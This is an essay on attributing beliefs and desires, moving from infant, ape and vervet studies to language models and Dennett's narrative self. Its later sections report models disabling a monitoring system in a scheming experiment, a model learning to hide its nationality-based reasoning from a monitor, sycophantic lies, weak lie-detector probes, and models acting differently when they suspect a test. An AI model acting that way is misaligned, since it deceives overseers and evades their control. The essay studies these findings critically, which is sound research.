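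How infants imitate is also evidence of how they read actions. Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) had a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead while 14-month-olds watched. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. Most of the others in the blanket group used their hands. They seem to have treated the blanket as her reason for using her forehead, which didn't apply to them because their own hands were free.

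Liu et al. (2019) found some sensitivity to the efficiency of a reach in three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick anything up, so infants may not need to learn about efficiency by reaching for things themselves. These infants looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach if the object changed when the hand touched it. They showed no such preference if a short gap in space and time separated the reach from the change.

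Older infants also apply the principle to groups. In *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, Mascaro and Csibra (2022) showed 14-month-olds two agents working together, each acting efficiently given what the other did. The infants looked longer when the pair's combined effort was greater than necessary.

### How hard will it jump?

An observer who assumes that an agent acts efficiently can predict how it will pursue a goal, but not which of two goals it prefers. Shari Liu, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether infants can work out such preferences in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017).

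In one of their animations, an agent jumps a low barrier to reach one target but refuses to jump a medium one. To reach another target, it jumps the medium barrier but refuses a high one. It reaches both targets equally often, so counting its successes doesn't reveal a preference. But suppose the low, medium and high jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and the agent jumps only if the target is worth more than the effort. The first target must then be worth between 1 and 2 units, and the second between 2 and 3.

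The infants then saw the agent choose between the two targets with no barriers. They looked longer when it chose the first target. They did the same when the agent had to climb ramps or cross gaps instead of jumping. Infants therefore seem to have some general idea of effort and to infer value from it, much as the models of adult judgement infer goals from actions.

This result doesn't require infants to attribute beliefs, since the agent could see everything that mattered. But it is some evidence against the claim that infants reason about action without attributing any mental states. How much effort an agent would make to reach the other side of the road is a fact about the agent, not just about the place. An infant who keeps track of such facts and uses them to predict a new choice is using something that plays much the same role as a desire.

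### Do infants know about false beliefs?

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) reported that 15-month-olds could attribute false beliefs. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. In the crucial condition, the toy moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. When she came to get it, the infants looked longer if she reached into the box where the toy really was. They seemed to expect her to act on her mistaken belief, more than two years before most children pass the Sally-Anne test.

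Other researchers used anticipatory looking, in which a camera records where the child looks before the person acts. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) reviewed tests of both kinds and concluded that infants in their second year can already attribute false beliefs. They argue that older children fail when asked directly because answering a question makes extra demands on them. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) add a second principle alongside efficiency, that agents act consistently with what they want and believe. On this view, infants already take something like the intentional stance.

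Perner and Ted Ruffman offered a simpler explanation in 2005. Infants may have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule predicts that the woman will reach into the first box, and an infant can use it without thinking about what she believes. Another suggestion is that infants look longer because the final scene differs more from what they noticed and remembered earlier, and that they would do so even if the scene had no people in it.

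Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) take a position in between. They suggest that toddlers first understand mistakes in a practical way, by responding appropriately to a misinformed person in front of them. At preschool age, children become able to think about that person's view from the outside, compare it with the facts and predict what the person will do. This would explain why a child might help a confused adult but fail the Sally-Anne test.

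The results have also come into doubt. Several laboratories failed to replicate the anticipatory-looking findings with toddlers, and some failed with adults. Adults know that people can be mistaken, so the failures with adults suggest that the method is unreliable. This casts doubt on the original findings, but it also means that a failed replication doesn't show that toddlers can't recognize false beliefs.

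ManyBabies 2, a collaboration among many laboratories, therefore began with an easier question. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested whether people's eye movements differ depending on whether an agent knows something. The 703 adults' eye movements did, but those of the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted. In pilot studies, toddlers had looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take it. So the method can detect that toddlers expect an agent to pursue its goal, but the researchers found no clear sign that they consider what the agent knows.

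The study did not test false beliefs, and Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or just didn't show it. For now, the evidence that infants expect efficient action is much stronger than the evidence that they attribute false beliefs, because the efficiency effect appears in many kinds of experiment and disappears in the control conditions where it should.

### What does a vervet monkey mean?

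Dennett applied the intentional stance to wild animals in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983). His main example was the vervet monkey, which gives different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler had played recordings of these calls to vervets when no predator was near. The monkeys ran into trees at the leopard call, looked up at the eagle call and looked down at the snake call.

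The recordings show what the calls do to listeners, but not why the caller calls. Suppose Tom sees a leopard and calls, and Sam hears him. Dennett sorts the possible explanations by how many mental states they stack inside one another:

- **Zero-order:** Tom has no beliefs or desires, and the sight of a leopard simply makes him call.
- **First-order:** Tom wants Sam to run into the trees.
- **Second-order:** Tom wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard.
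- **Third-order:** Tom wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run into the trees.

Anyone who takes the intentional stance has beliefs about someone's beliefs and desires, and so is at least a second-order system. Premack and Woodruff had in effect asked whether Sarah was one.

Dennett advised trying a generous explanation, working out what else it predicts, and checking. If Tom calls because he wants others to run, he should keep quiet when there is nobody to hear him. Seyfarth told Dennett that a vervet travelling alone climbs a tree silently when it sees a leopard, which counts against the zero-order explanation. Seyfarth also described a fight between two bands in which a monkey on the losing side gave a leopard call when there was no leopard. Both bands ran for the trees and the fight ended. Nobody can tell from one case whether the monkey meant to deceive anyone.

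Cheney and Seyfarth later described a male called Kitui who gave false leopard alarms when a strange male tried to approach his group. The stranger would stay in his tree, as if Kitui had made him believe there was a leopard. But sometimes Kitui then climbed down and walked across open ground towards the stranger, still calling, which he would not do if he were trying to convince the stranger that a leopard was nearby. It looks more as if Kitui had learned that the call kept other monkeys in trees, which requires only the first-order explanation.

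### Apes that expect a mistake

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists at first answered no to Premack and Woodruff's question and put it aside. Thirty years after the original paper, however, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

Some of this evidence, discussed by Call (2001), comes from competition over food. Brian Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one into a room with two pieces of food. A barrier hid one piece from the dominant chimpanzee, and the other lay in the open. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the hidden piece more often, as we would expect if it knew what its rival could see.

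Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reply that the chimpanzee could follow a rule about behaviour, such as "leave food alone if a dominant has faced it". To judge what a rival sees, a chimpanzee must first notice which way it is facing. They argue that since the chimpanzee could act on that observation directly, the idea of seeing explains nothing more and doesn't simplify the account. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, had similarly argued that chance, learned associations or reasoning about non-mental categories could explain imitation, deception and several other kinds of evidence.

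Povinelli and Vonk are right about any single experiment by Dennett's standard of description length, because one behavioral rule is at least as short as one attribution of a mental state. But each new experiment may need a new rule, whereas "chimpanzees know what others can see" applies to all of them. Their argument from economy therefore weakens as apes succeed in more varied experiments.

Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) tested apes for false belief with films designed to hold their attention. In one film, a person in an ape suit hides in one of two haystacks while a man watches. The man goes away, and the ape-suited character moves to the other haystack and then leaves. When the man came back with a stick, 30 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked at one of the haystacks before he struck. Of these, 20 looked first at the one where he would expect the character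 to be. In a second film, about a stolen stone, 17 out of 22 looked first at the box where the person searching would expect the stone to be. Guessing would produce a result at least as good about one time in 20 for the first film and one time in 120 for the second. The hiding places were empty at the end of both films, so the apes weren't just looking where they knew the object was.

Heyes suggested that the movements and colours in the films might have drawn the apes' attention without the apes thinking about minds at all. Krupenye and colleagues responded in 2017 by replacing the man and his enemy with simple shapes, and the apes no longer looked first at the predicted place. This makes Heyes's explanation less likely, but the apes could still have been using a rule that people search where they last saw something.

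In 1998, Heyes herself had proposed a way to exclude rules of this kind. The animal first tries on two pairs of goggles that look different, one it can see through and one it can't. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. It has never watched anyone else wear them, so it can use only its own experience of them to judge whether that person can see.

Kano et al. (2019) used a barrier in much the same way. Some apes learned at close range that it was opaque, and others learned that they could see through it. All then watched the same video, in which an actor sees an object go under one of two boxes and then goes behind the barrier. While he is there, the object moves to the other box, and then somebody takes it away. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque expected him to search where he had last seen the object.

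Since every ape saw the actor behave in the same way, a rule about his behaviour can't explain the difference. A defender of rules could say that the apes learned from their own experience that the barrier cuts people off from what happens on the other side, but knowing that is already most of knowing that someone can't see. It is less certain that the apes attributed a false belief, because they might have ignored the events the actor missed and predicted his action from the remaining facts.

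A recent experiment shows that apes can use such an understanding to get what they want. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Luke Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos. Each sat across a table from a partner while a second person hid a treat under one of three cups. The bonobo could always see where the treat went, but in some trials a barrier blocked the partner's view. The partner then asked where the treat was and waited ten seconds before choosing a cup. If he found the treat, the bonobo got to eat it. When the partner hadn't seen where the treat went, the bonobos pointed about 1.5 seconds sooner and in about 20% more trials.

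The experiment tested only three bonobos, all of which had lived closely with people. They might have learned to point whenever a barrier had stood in front of their partner, and unlike Kano's apes, they had no experience that would distinguish one barrier from another. The experiment also tested whether they understood ignorance, not false belief. In a harder version, the partner would see the treat go under one cup, and someone would then move it to another while he wasn't looking. If he reached for the wrong cup without asking anything, a bonobo that understood his mistake should quickly point to the right one, but it should sit still if he reached for the same cup and the treat was under it.

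## Do language models have beliefs and goals?

Unlike infants and apes, a language model can answer questions about its beliefs. But it learned to give such answers from text that people wrote, so it might give them even if it had no beliefs.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Its developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing text. In post-training, they adjust it, often by rewarding replies that people rate highly, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a fallacy to argue, as sceptics often do, that such a system only predicts the next word and therefore believes nothing. They say this confuses what the training rewarded with what the trained network does. As Herrmann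 and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, evolution rewarded our ancestors for passing on their genes, and they came to track the truth as a by-product.

### Predicting a chatbot's replies

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5. He asked whether the novelist Balzac ever married, and where. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day. From the design stance, we could predict that the reply would suit the question, but not what it would be. If we treat the system as believing what it has just said, we can predict that it will answer no, as it did.

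Frankish adopts Dennett's theory because it is generous in attributing mental states. Even so, he concludes that language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also follow Dennett. They hold that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps us predict what it does. For example, a programmer may say that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using a different software tool, and he can then work out what to add to his prompt. Smith et al. think that representing a belief internally might be enough for a model to have it, but is not necessary.

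Language models seem harder to interpret than animals. Food is usually a good guess at what a dog wants, but nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything. Its apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt. And in an ordinary chat it only produces words, so we can't check what it says against what it does, as we can when someone calls a bridge safe but won't walk across it. This check is easier with models that work as agents, because they also run programs and edit files.

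Millière and Buckner report a bolder argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. They argue that models have beliefs and intentions because answering a question involves both, and we constantly say, and mean, that models answer questions. But a sceptic who denies that models have beliefs will also deny that they answer questions in the sense that involves beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that many people will find Dennett's test too dependent on the interpreter, and asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent.

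Sceptics also point to models' silly mistakes. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's ark. Such mistakes don't show that a system has no beliefs, any more than the wrong change at the lemonade stand did. But they make the intentional stance less useful, unless we can also predict when they will happen.

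### A board inside the network

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start from the inner states of language models. They argue that these states meet several conditions philosophers have placed on representations. The states must carry information about the world, help to cause the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, and share the structure of what they represent. They must also have arisen through a process of selection, which training provides.

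Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then used its internal activity to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In later experiments, described by Millière and Buckner, changing the internal state for one square changed the model's next move to suit the altered board, so the model was using this information.

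Other work suggests that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules of thumb, which sometimes conflict, rather than on a single coherent model of the game. An inner-state realist could still say that Othello-GPT represents the board, but would find it harder to say that it has a consistent view of the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They find the evidence from models playing games suggestive but not decisive.

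### How a truth probe works

Researchers look for something more like a belief by checking whether a network processes true sentences differently from false ones. They use a probe, a small separate program that predicts some feature of the input from the network's internal numbers.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe the method for a model with 32 layers of processing, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token. The researcher enters "The city of Paris is in France." and records the numbers at the full stop, where the network has had a chance to combine information from the whole sentence. Subtracting the average over all the training sentences gives a list of numbers, h. The probe never receives the sentence itself. It has a weight for each number, and calculates:

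P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

Here w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. If there were only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, a sentence that produced 1.5 and 1 would get a total of 2, and so an 88% probability of being true. One that produced −0.5 and 1 would get a total of −2, and so a 12% probability. The researcher chooses the weights that best fit sentences already known to be true or false, then tests the probe on new ones. Geometrically, the weights define a "truth direction" in the space of the network's possible states.

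A successful probe shows that the information is there, but Herrmann and Levinstein propose four further conditions for calling a state belief-like, each of which can be met to different degrees. *Accuracy* requires the state to match the truth on matters where we would expect the model to be right, much as Davidson's interpreter assumes that a stranger is right about whether it is raining. *Coherence* requires the state to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the state to work for every subject, including cities and numbers. *Use* requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output.

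A probe can be accurate without detecting what a model believes, because researchers can train it only on sentences whose truth they know. Nearly all the true ones are also widely believed and easy to verify online, so the probe might be detecting one of those properties instead. Researchers can also test for coherence, which doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's confidence in "even" and in "odd" should add up to 100%. However, a probe would also pass this test if it detected any of many other properties, such as being true in some fictional world.

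### Sentences with "not"

Truth probes can easily pick up something other than truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence that large models represent truth along a single direction, and that a probe trained on one topic can work on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with those of a program that used only the wording of the sentences. After training on sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the program judged Spanish translations with 0.49 accuracy, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97.

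But when the training sentences all had the form "x is larger than y" and the test sentences had the form "x is smaller than y", the wording program got every answer wrong, presumably because it had learned to expect the bigger number first. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, and the one for a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. So even in a large model, a probe finds truth only if its training sentences contain no pattern that is easier to find.

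In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by proposing two truth directions. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. One direction carries t, and the other carries t × p. A probe that gives them weights a and b therefore calculates:

a × t + b × t × p = t × (a + b × p)

The probe's output is t × (a + b) on ordinary sentences and t × (a − b) on negated ones. If the weights are equal, the output on negated sentences is zero, so the probe can't tell true from false. If b is larger, the probe labels true negated sentences false and false ones true. Training on ordinary sentences alone can't reveal the problem, because the probe works on them whatever the balance between a and b.

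Poulis and colleagues found that this two-dimensional description fits only one stage of the processing. In layers 4 to 10 of their main model, probes trained on ordinary sentences labelled almost all true negated sentences false and almost all false ones true. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12, which Bürger's team had studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction became dominant and the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

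The probes were most reliable for recalled facts. They generalised much less well when the model had to work something out, such as whether exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. A person who has never considered this question also has to count before believing the answer, so the result is compatible with models having beliefs, though it is evidence against a single truth direction that works for everything.

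### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but all of them did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

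This failure has two possible explanations. The model may know that the user is wrong and agree anyway, or it may have changed its mind, since a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence that a person is right about mathematics. If it changed its mind, there is no lie for the probe to find. A probe trained on all the types of data together did detect the sycophantic answers, so the model's internal states differ when it gives in. That difference doesn't show whether the model still holds its first opinion.

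In their other experiment, which bears on the condition of use, they pushed the network's states along different truth directions and observed how its answers changed. Directions specific to one subject made it more confident of correct answers, while the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The general direction, though the most uniform candidate for belief, may therefore do little to guide what the model says, and the directions that do guide it are less uniform.

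Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that were visible in their written reasoning. Detectors based on internal states had worked on models that were simply told to lie, and worked better on more capable models, but they performed much worse on the 13 trained models. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

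### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think even perfect probes could not settle whether language models have beliefs. During a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and reason from this, without believing it. Her acceptance is consistent with other things she accepts, it guides what she does, and she could accept claims on any subject. Such a state could meet most of the conditions for belief, but unlike belief, it depends on the situation. When deciding at home whether to lend the client her car, she would go by what she believes.

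One proposal is to study behaviour across many situations first, then use probes and similar tools to explain it. For instance, one could ask a model whether two medicines are safe to take together, posing the question in a pub quiz, in a novel and in a nurse's request for advice, while also varying the evidence. A belief should change with the evidence but not with the setting. This seems a sound way to distinguish a belief from an answer that only suits the setting, though people's beliefs are not perfectly stable across settings either.

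*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model answers related questions consistently before attributing a belief to it. Larger models pass this check more often, which is some evidence of stability. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) has a more ambitious aim, which he calls thought logging. A system would use a model's mechanisms and behaviour to record all of its relevant beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence over time. Friedman and Duede's point applies here too, because the log could record belief where it should record acceptance.

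In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models partly because models did little beyond producing text and did not plan far ahead. That reason is much weaker now that models carry out long software projects, in which a false belief about a file leads to a visible mistake.

### Do models want anything?

Consistent choices are one sign of desires. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested for this consistency in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by repeatedly asking models which of two outcomes they preferred. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a loop, in which it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models' choices could also be predicted more accurately by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, and assuming that the model would usually pick the outcome with the higher number.

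This pattern in the answers is real, but it may not extend far beyond them. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural values models express in surveys vary greatly with how the questions are presented. A model could have one consistent set of preferences in one format and a different set in another. It could also answer consistently because it has learned what a certain kind of person would choose. To show that the preferences are the model's goals, one would want to see them guide its actions when nobody has asked it to choose.

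Tom Everitt and colleagues studied how models act on assigned goals in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models tasks such as building a tall tower from blocks. They also tested the separate skills involved, such as measuring blocks and carrying out a plan, and estimated how well each model would do if it used these skills fully. Suppose a model's skills should let it succeed 80% of the time, random choices would succeed 20% of the time, and the model actually succeeds 50% of the time. It has achieved half of the improvement over random choice that its skills allow.

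Most of the models performed worse than their abilities allowed, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. One could say that the models didn't try hard enough, or that combining skills is itself a skill that the separate tests didn't measure. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests it reflects something general about each model. But these were models from early 2025, and today's agents are far better at long tasks.

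### What Nim wanted

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers have attributed too much to subjects that seem to use language before. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This looked like a new name for the swan, but Washoe might have been signing "water" and "bird" separately.

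Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. Unlike most of his colleagues, he recorded every session. When he studied the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. He seemed to have learned that he would get food if he kept signing.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models took steps such as disabling a monitoring system, but they may have been either pursuing a goal of their own or following the instruction. Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the risk, but they ask researchers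 to use control conditions, rely less on anecdotes and clearly state the more mundane explanations.

Smith and colleagues give an example of how hard it can be to choose between explanations. Researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of criticism that happened to be rewarded. The same question arises about a dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden. If the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it may be thinking about what the owner believes.

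Researchers can test explanations based on beliefs and goals much better in language models than in chimpanzees. They can change one sentence of a prompt and rerun it a thousand times, and the model remembers nothing of the earlier runs. But current models often consider whether they are being tested. This makes predictions drawn from tests less reliable, because a model may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

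### The network, the conversation or the character?

Before taking the intentional stance towards a chatbot, one has to decide which thing is the agent. Frankish rules out the abstract model type, such as GPT-4, because abstract things don't cause anything. He assumes the agent is a copy of the network running on a server, but mentions that each chat session might be a separate agent.

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued that language models play roles, because they have learned from text by and about all sorts of people. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't want to kill anyone. When a prompt cast Gemini as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, it wrote a scene in which the agent lied to the president. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini itself was trying to deceive anybody.

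*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) objects that role-play normally requires someone to play the role. An actor in a murder scene has beliefs of his own, including the belief that the murder isn't real. If we explain all of a model's apparent beliefs as role-play, we still have to say what is playing the role.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes that a neural network learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant, and users mostly talk to this character. The account leaves open how far the network has goals beyond those of the characters.

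This account makes predictions. Smith and colleagues, for example, mention emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. This is less surprising if training selects a character than if it only adds a habit, because someone who does one malicious thing is likely to do others.

An experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how much the choice of target matters. They told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Suppose a user asks what it is, then tells it to stop role-playing and asks again. The possible targets suggest different answers:

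| Where we locate the belief | First answer | After "stop role-playing" |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network, which normally calls itself Gemini | Gemini | Gemini |
| A character that Gemini knowingly plays | Qwen | Gemini |
| This conversation, which starts with what the instructions say | Qwen | Qwen |

The last row fits the Qwen case best. It was very hard to get Gemini to stop calling itself Qwen, though strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. The middle row fits the secret agent and similar roles, which Gemini nearly always dropped when asked. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect, so it wasn't just following its instructions stubbornly. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself. One could also say that the character may have stayed the same, since Qwen is an assistant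 too, and been misinformed about who made it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whether probes follow the character's beliefs or the usual assistant's. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers from the characters and the ordinary assistant. They then tested whether probes scored the assistant's true answers above the characters' false ones. A score of 1 means always, and 0.5 is chance.

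In the easier test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder one, both answers followed the character's prompt. A further test separated truth from obedience. For example, the instructions asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to prefer "(13)" to "[11]". These are some of the results for the model Llama 3.3 70B:

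| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first three probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed the instructions as well as whether it was true. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last one to avoid this by including true answers that broke the instructions. That probe's success suggests that while the network plays a flat-earther, it still carries information about the shape of the Earth that the flat-earther would reject.

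It is less certain that this information is the assistant's belief. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant normally answers correctly, so its beliefs always matched the truth. If, on questions the assistant consistently gets wrong, the probe's output matched its usual wrong answer rather than the truth, even while the model was playing someone who disagreed, that would be much better evidence that the probe was detecting a belief.

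## The self as a pattern

The flat-earther that a language model plays exists only in what the model writes. Dennett argued in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992) that people's selves have much in common with such characters. An object's centre of gravity depends on where its mass is, and a self similarly depends on the story a body tells about itself in words and actions. Both are abstract objects that help people predict what something will do.

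Dennett imagines an engine whose centre of gravity happens to move along the same path as one iron atom in its crankshaft. The centre of gravity still wouldn't be that atom. He thinks anyone who expects neuroscientists to find the self in a particular brain cell is making the same mistake.

If selves are like fictional characters, some questions about them have no answer. Aristotle either had a mole on his left shoulder blade or did not, but there is no fact about whether Sherlock Holmes had one, because Conan Doyle never said. John Updike could have filled such gaps in the life of his character Rabbit Angstrom by writing another novel about Rabbit's youth, though he would have been inventing the answers. Dennett thinks people invent answers about themselves all the time. For example, a man who has never considered whether he is ambitious may partly settle the matter by answering, if he then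 lives by his answer.

### Gilbert

It seems that a character needs a real self to invent it, as Ishmael needed Herman Melville. Dennett replies with a computer that writes novels. Nobody has told it which novel to write, and it isn't conscious. It prints "Call me Gilbert" and goes on to produce Gilbert's autobiography. Readers can get to know Gilbert and guess what he will do next, but he isn't the computer, its designers or anything in its circuits. (Dennett's first audience, in 1983, had to imagine such a machine. Language models now write stories of this kind every day.)

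Dennett then gives the computer wheels and a camera, and Gilbert's story begins to match the robot's adventures. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, somebody who looks like you soon hits Gilbert in the story. When the robot gets locked in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and after you let it out, it sends you a thank-you note from Gilbert. Dennett says that the computer still knows nothing about the world, not even that it is creating a character, and that the same is true of your brain.

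The first machine shows that a character needs no self behind it. The robot is a less convincing example because, by Dennett's own definition, it is an intentional system. Anyone can predict that it will call for help if someone shuts the closet door. It must also have inner states that register doors and blows to keep its story true, so it is odd to say that it knows nothing. But none of those inner states is Gilbert, just as none of the dots in frame D is a bar.

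Sometimes a person's words and actions make better sense as the stories of two characters. Dennett would then say that the body has two selves. This would be no more magical than giving an object two centres of gravity if physicists found that useful. He applies this idea to people with multiple personality disorder. He suspects that eager therapists helped to invent many of their patients' extra selves, but he was convinced by evidence that some patients had developed two, three or four before therapy began.

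Lynne Rudder Baker criticised Dennett for making the self a fiction. Dennett replied in *Artifactual selves* that the self is an abstraction, like the equator, dollars or software, and not an illusion. Hiller argues in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves* that stories can't bring selves into existence if there are no real selves to begin with. Dennett's comparison with dollars suggests an answer, since people created dollars partly by how they talk and act. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, keeps Dennett's analogy with a centre of gravity but bases the self on a person's psychology instead of their story. This works better for a miser who calls himself generous, because anyone predicting him should ignore much of what he says about himself.

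### Reasons that people make up

Dennett cites Michael Gazzaniga's research on split-brain patients as evidence that people invent parts of their stories. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains. In one group of experiments, a patient reached into a closed bag with the left hand and had to say what was in it. Touch signals from the left hand go to the right half of the brain, but the left half usually controls speech, so the half that produced the answer hadn't received those signals.

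Some patients found a way round this. If the object was a pencil, the left hand pressed the point into its own palm. Pain signals go to both halves, so the left half learned that the object was sharp and began to guess. The right half produced a smile or some other sign when a guess was close. Gazzaniga concluded that an ordinary mind is also a bundle of partly separate systems that cooperate in ways like this. The experiment is good evidence of cooperation, but it doesn't show anyone telling a false story.

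In 1978, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported better evidence of invention. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking left half of his brain had not seen the snow, so it explained the shovel using the chicken claw it had seen.

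Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people with intact brains do something similar. In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The share who chose each pair rose from left to right, from 12% to 17%, 31% and 40%. If position had made no difference, the pair on the right would have been chosen this often in only about one in a hundred such experiments. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

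In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. But the students explained their answers by saying, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

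Nisbett and Wilson also reported that people who had only read about an experiment guessed much the same reasons that the participants gave for their choices. They concluded that people explain their choices with shared theories about why anyone would make them, and that these explanations are right when the theories are right.

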